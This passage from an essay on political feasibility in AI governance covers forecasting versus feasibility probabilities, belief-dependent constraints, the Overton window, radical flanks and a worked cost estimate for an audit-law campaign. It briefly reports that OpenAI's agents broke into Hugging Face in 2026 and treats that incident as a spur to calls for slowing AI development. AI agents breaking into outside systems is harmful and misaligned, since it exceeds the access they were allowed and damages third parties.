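which is the probability of *O* if an agent takes *A*, the best action open to it. The agent's own reluctance doesn't count against feasibility, because she doesn't want to excuse people from duties they merely dislike. Other people's reluctance does count, as a soft constraint. If an audit bill reached President Trump's desk, signing it would be entirely feasible for him. For an advocacy group, getting it signed might be nearly hopeless.

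This differs from the probability that a forecaster reports. Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing with a well-run campaign and a 1 percent chance without one, and the chance that anyone runs such a campaign is 10 percent. The philosophers' measure is 20 percent. The forecaster's is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or about 3 percent. An advocate deciding whether to start the campaign needs the philosophers' measure, while a company deciding whether to prepare for the law needs the forecaster's.

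David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that an account of feasibility that assumes people try will miss whatever stops them from trying. The objection matters a great deal in legislatures. Silva (2019) defends Gilabert and Lawford-Smith in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, arguing that a senator's fear of losing her seat is irrelevant to whether she can vote for a health care bill. That seems right if the question is whether to blame her, but a forecaster who ignored her fear would get the vote wrong.

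Gilabert also explains why a graded measure of feasibility is more useful than a yes-or-no one. His strikers must choose between demanding a 20 percent raise and a 10 percent one. If the larger demand has a 60 percent chance of success and the smaller one a 95 percent chance, the larger has the higher expected raise, 12 percent against 9.5 percent, but workers who can't pay their rent might sensibly choose the smaller. Similarly, an advocate who thinks that having no federal AI law at all would be disastrous may prefer a likely weak bill to an unlikely strong one, even if the strong one has the higher expected value.

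### Constraints that move

Soft constraints can change greatly. Silva cites surveys in which Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 12.6 percent in 1988 to 54.9 percent in 2014, a year before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Wiens argues that an outcome people can reach later was feasible all along, though only by a long route. Silva replies that legalisation did have low feasibility in the 1980s, because part of the later change came from younger people replacing older ones, which campaigners could not speed up.

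Support for same-sex marriage grew partly because younger generations replaced older ones. In 2017, 73 percent of Millennials supported it, compared with 41 percent of the oldest generation. This makes the example less encouraging for advocates of AI governance, since those who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years can't wait for a new generation of voters.

Silva also discusses "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but take effect many years later, when the people who would resist them have had time to adjust or retire. Illinois used a mild version when it delayed its frontier audits until 2028. But the delay also gives opponents time to get the law postponed or replaced, as happened to the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's AI Act. Silva acknowledges that such laws work best where they are hard to repeal, and his example is a constitutional amendment. A late start probably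 makes an ordinary statute easier to enact but less likely to ever take effect.

### Limits that exist because people believe in them

Majone uses the term "pseudo-constraints" for supposed limits that don't actually restrict what can be done. Some are mistakes, like the chip industry's warning that location tracking might be infeasible. Others hold only as long as people believe in them.

Suppose a campaign for an audit law needs $10 million, and funders will pay only if they think the law has at least a 10 percent chance of passing. Its chance is 20 percent with the money and 2 percent without it. If an analyst the funders trust forecasts 20 percent, they pay, and if she forecasts 2 percent, they don't. Either forecast becomes accurate once she publishes it. The 2 percent forecast would even get a better Brier score on average, about 0.02 compared with 0.16, although it leaves the law's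 chance 18 percentage points lower.

Legislators can also make a bill fail by expecting it to fail. A member who would vote for it if it had a chance of passing has little reason to anger donors by supporting it when everyone says it will fail.

Economists worried about judging political feasibility long before AI policy existed. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Politically Impossible* (2016) warns that an economist who tries to judge what is politically practicable may stop pursuing lines of analysis that people consider impossible, "rightly or wrongly". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Politically Impossible*, the economist W. H. Hutt argued that economists shape public opinion, so neither opinion nor policy will change if they keep withholding their real views. Philbrook's *'Realism' in Policy Espousal* (1953) addressed the charge that economists are unrealistic, and the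 Mises Institute credits him with the point that the proposals people seem least likely to accept may be the most desirable.

Plenty of proposals are unpopular because they are bad, and most obstacles to AI laws don't depend on whether people believe the laws can pass. Trump won't sign an audit bill just because an analyst raises her forecast. To find out whether a limit does depend on belief, she can ask who would act differently if everyone thought the bill could pass, and whether that would be enough to pass it. If the answer is a few funders and eight wavering senators, the limit may be partly a pseudo-constraint. But publishing an inflated forecast is a poor way to remove it, because funders who lose money on one will trust the next one less.

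### Asking for what can pass or for what is needed

A government could forbid large training runs without strong evidence of safety and require outside auditors to inspect developers every quarter. Or it could let developers audit themselves and report whatever their staff judge dangerous. The second approach is much easier to get adopted but does much less. People in AI governance call this the trade-off between usefulness and feasibility.

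The trade-off between usefulness and feasibility has exceptions. Companies already want to stop thieves from copying their models, so a security rule can be both useful and fairly easy to pass. Good evidence that a rule would prevent a disaster can also increase support for it, at least among people who fear that disaster.

One argument for working on what can pass now is that a sponsor who forces a hopeless vote uses up favours and may find colleagues less willing to help next time. A bold bill also alarms its targets. Opposition to SB 1047 in California's Senate grew even though the sponsor kept weakening the text. And an ambitious proposal can do damage if it passes without anyone checking that it is feasible. Majone (2015), in *Public policymaking and its analysis at National and European Levels*, blames a "culture of total optimism" for the way European leaders created the euro. They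 admitted countries such as Greece without asking what would happen if things went wrong, and they set no procedure for a member to leave.

However, the evidence on provoking opposition is weaker than it looks. The largest AI super PAC fight of 2026 was against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier safety law, which had passed. Companies seem to organise against any proposal that threatens them, whether or not it passes, so advocates could avoid a fight only by proposing nothing that matters to those companies.

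Supporters of asking for what is needed argue that nobody else will make the case for it and that somebody may need the proposal later. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 convened experts and, a year later, signed a narrower law with the same compute threshold. Supporters also fear that a weak standard will prevent stronger ones, although the state transparency laws offer evidence both for and against this. The weakness in their argument is that they can always credit a failed campaign with whatever happens next.

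Much of the disagreement is about whether political will or detailed proposals are scarcer. Some people in AI governance think political will grows on its own as AI systems become more alarming, and that detailed proposals are what is missing. They point to 2023, when public alarm about AI was new and the best-known demand was for a pause, with no legislative text. Others answer that someone has to build political will first, and that regulators can fill in the details later.

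The summer of 2026 was a partial test, and the result favours the second group. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act already had a draft hundreds of pages long. Five months later, Congress had still not passed the bill. Having a draft ready was evidently not enough to get it passed, though Congress would have had less to work with without one.

### The Overton window

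Advocates who ask for more than they can get often appeal to the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support without risking the next election. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the 1990s while working at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He thought politicians mostly find out where the window is and stay inside it, so a think tank should work on changing what the public finds acceptable. In the popular version of the idea, loudly demanding something extreme also makes a moderate demand look reasonable.

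Critics object that the Overton window predicts nothing, because whether a proposal was inside it is known only once the proposal has passed or failed. The idea also puts policies on a single line and assumes one audience. But the president and Congress had different windows in June 2026, when the Trump administration made a developer seek permission to offer its models while a licensing statute remained as unlikely as before.

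The history of preemption shows how hard the popular version is to test. The June 2026 draft attracted Democratic sponsors, perhaps because its three-year moratorium looked modest after the failed ten-year one. But the draft also created new federal duties for developers, which could alone explain the Democratic support.

Experiments give the popular version some support, but only under certain conditions. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to accompany a group of young offenders to the zoo. Of the students who heard only that request, 17 percent agreed. Among those who first heard about a much larger commitment, two years of weekly counselling, 25 percent agreed. Among those who first refused the larger commitment and then got the smaller request, 50 percent agreed. So most of the effect came from the asker's apparent concession. Just hearing about the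 larger commitment added only 8 percentage points, which could be chance with about 24 students in each group.

When one group asks Congress for audits and another demands a halt to AI development, the situation is closer to the 25 percent condition, because neither group has conceded anything.

### Radical flanks

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, on how radical flanks affect support for moderates in the animal rights and climate movements. People who read about a group using radical tactics, such as destroying property, supported the moderate group more. A radical agenda pursued by ordinary means did not have the same effect.

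In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's ring motorway, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, so other events may explain part of the 2.6-point rise.

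These results are a poor argument for extreme tactics on AI. Earlier experiments by Feinberg and Willer found that such tactics reduce support for the movement that uses them, and a senator may not keep the groups as separate as they are in a survey. Both studies also measured sympathy for organisations, which is very different from votes on a bill. The 2022 experiments give little reason to expect that a law-abiding campaign to halt frontier development will help the people asking for audits, though it may do no harm either.

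### The calls to slow down in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and both companies committed to bringing in the evaluators. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also asked for tools to pace development.

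Three years earlier, these would have been startling statements from AI companies and their staff, but they still fall short of a pause. Evaluators don't slow a training run, and asking for the tools to slow down leaves open when anyone should use them. The company leaders also failed to persuade Trump, who dismissed the danger two days later.

Advocates and the July breach both plausibly contributed to the change. Advocates had been asking for a slowdown for three and a half years, so their pressure alone doesn't explain why the change came that September. The breach explains the timing better, but not why company leaders talked about pace when they could have promised only better security. Advocates may help explain that response, because they had spent years making pace a familiar idea. Amodei's essay suggests a further cause, since he wrote that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves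 across the industry.

It may be impossible to say what share of the change each cause produced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such statements in 2026 was 2 percent with neither advocacy nor an incident, 5 percent with advocacy alone, 10 percent with an incident alone and 40 percent with both. Removing the advocacy lowers the chance by 30 percentage points, and removing the incident lowers it by 35. Those add up to 65 points, although the two together raised the chance by only 38. Each cause made the other more effective, so either one can truthfully be credited with most of the increase.

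Researchers could still find out whether each cause mattered. They could check how many of the 1,100 employees had signed earlier appeals, because people who already agreed in 2023 can't have changed their minds over the breach. For those who hadn't signed before, dated messages and drafts would be better evidence than memories. Researchers could also compare companies. If the breach was the main cause, willingness to sign should have risen more after July among staff at OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, than among staff elsewhere. If similar calls came from AI companies in countries with almost no safety campaigning, advocacy probably mattered less than its supporters think.

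### Two numbers and a price

Majone argues that a large part of feasibility analysis is weighing the advantages and disadvantages of relaxing a constraint. He says even a decision to accept present conditions needs that comparison, however rough. An analyst can apply this by reporting the chance of success under present conditions, the chance if one named condition changes, and what changing that condition would require.

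The concessions opponents win aren't always proportional to their size. In Norway, energy-intensive factories on the mainland won an exemption from the carbon tax, while the offshore oil industry had to pay it despite mattering far more to the economy (Skodvin 2007, *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*). Skodvin also cites a proposal to use the revenue from such taxes to compensate the companies they hurt. For an AI bill, the equivalent concession is usually preemption.

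An analyst might estimate the chance that a federal law requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers is enacted by January 3, 2029. The numbers here are illustrative. The named condition is that Trump publicly promises by the end of 2027 to sign such a law. She gives the law a 4 percent chance if he doesn't and a 40 percent chance if he does. She thinks he has a 5 percent chance of making the promise without a campaign to persuade him, and that a $10 million campaign aimed at people he listens to would raise that to 10 percent.

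| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Trump promises to sign | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of the law if he promises | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of the law if he doesn't | 4% | 4% |
| Overall chance of the law | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The campaign adds 1.8 percentage points, at about $5.6 million per point. A funder who heard only the 4% and 40% figures might think it adds 36.

Even that is probably too high. Trump is most likely to make the promise after something else has changed, such as a serious accident, which would also help the law directly. The 40 percent includes that help. If a promise that lobbyists won in a quiet year would give the law only a 25 percent chance, the campaign adds 5 percent of 21 points, or about one point for $10 million. Lawford-Smith's formula concerns what happens when someone acts, so it requires the kind of number the 25 percent represents.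 An advocate who uses the kind the 40 percent represents will overpay.

The analyst should set a deadline for the condition as well as for the law. If Trump has made no promise by the end of 2027, her forecast becomes 4 percent. The funder then has a year left to decide whether a different condition, such as enough Republican votes in both chambers to override a veto, would cost less.
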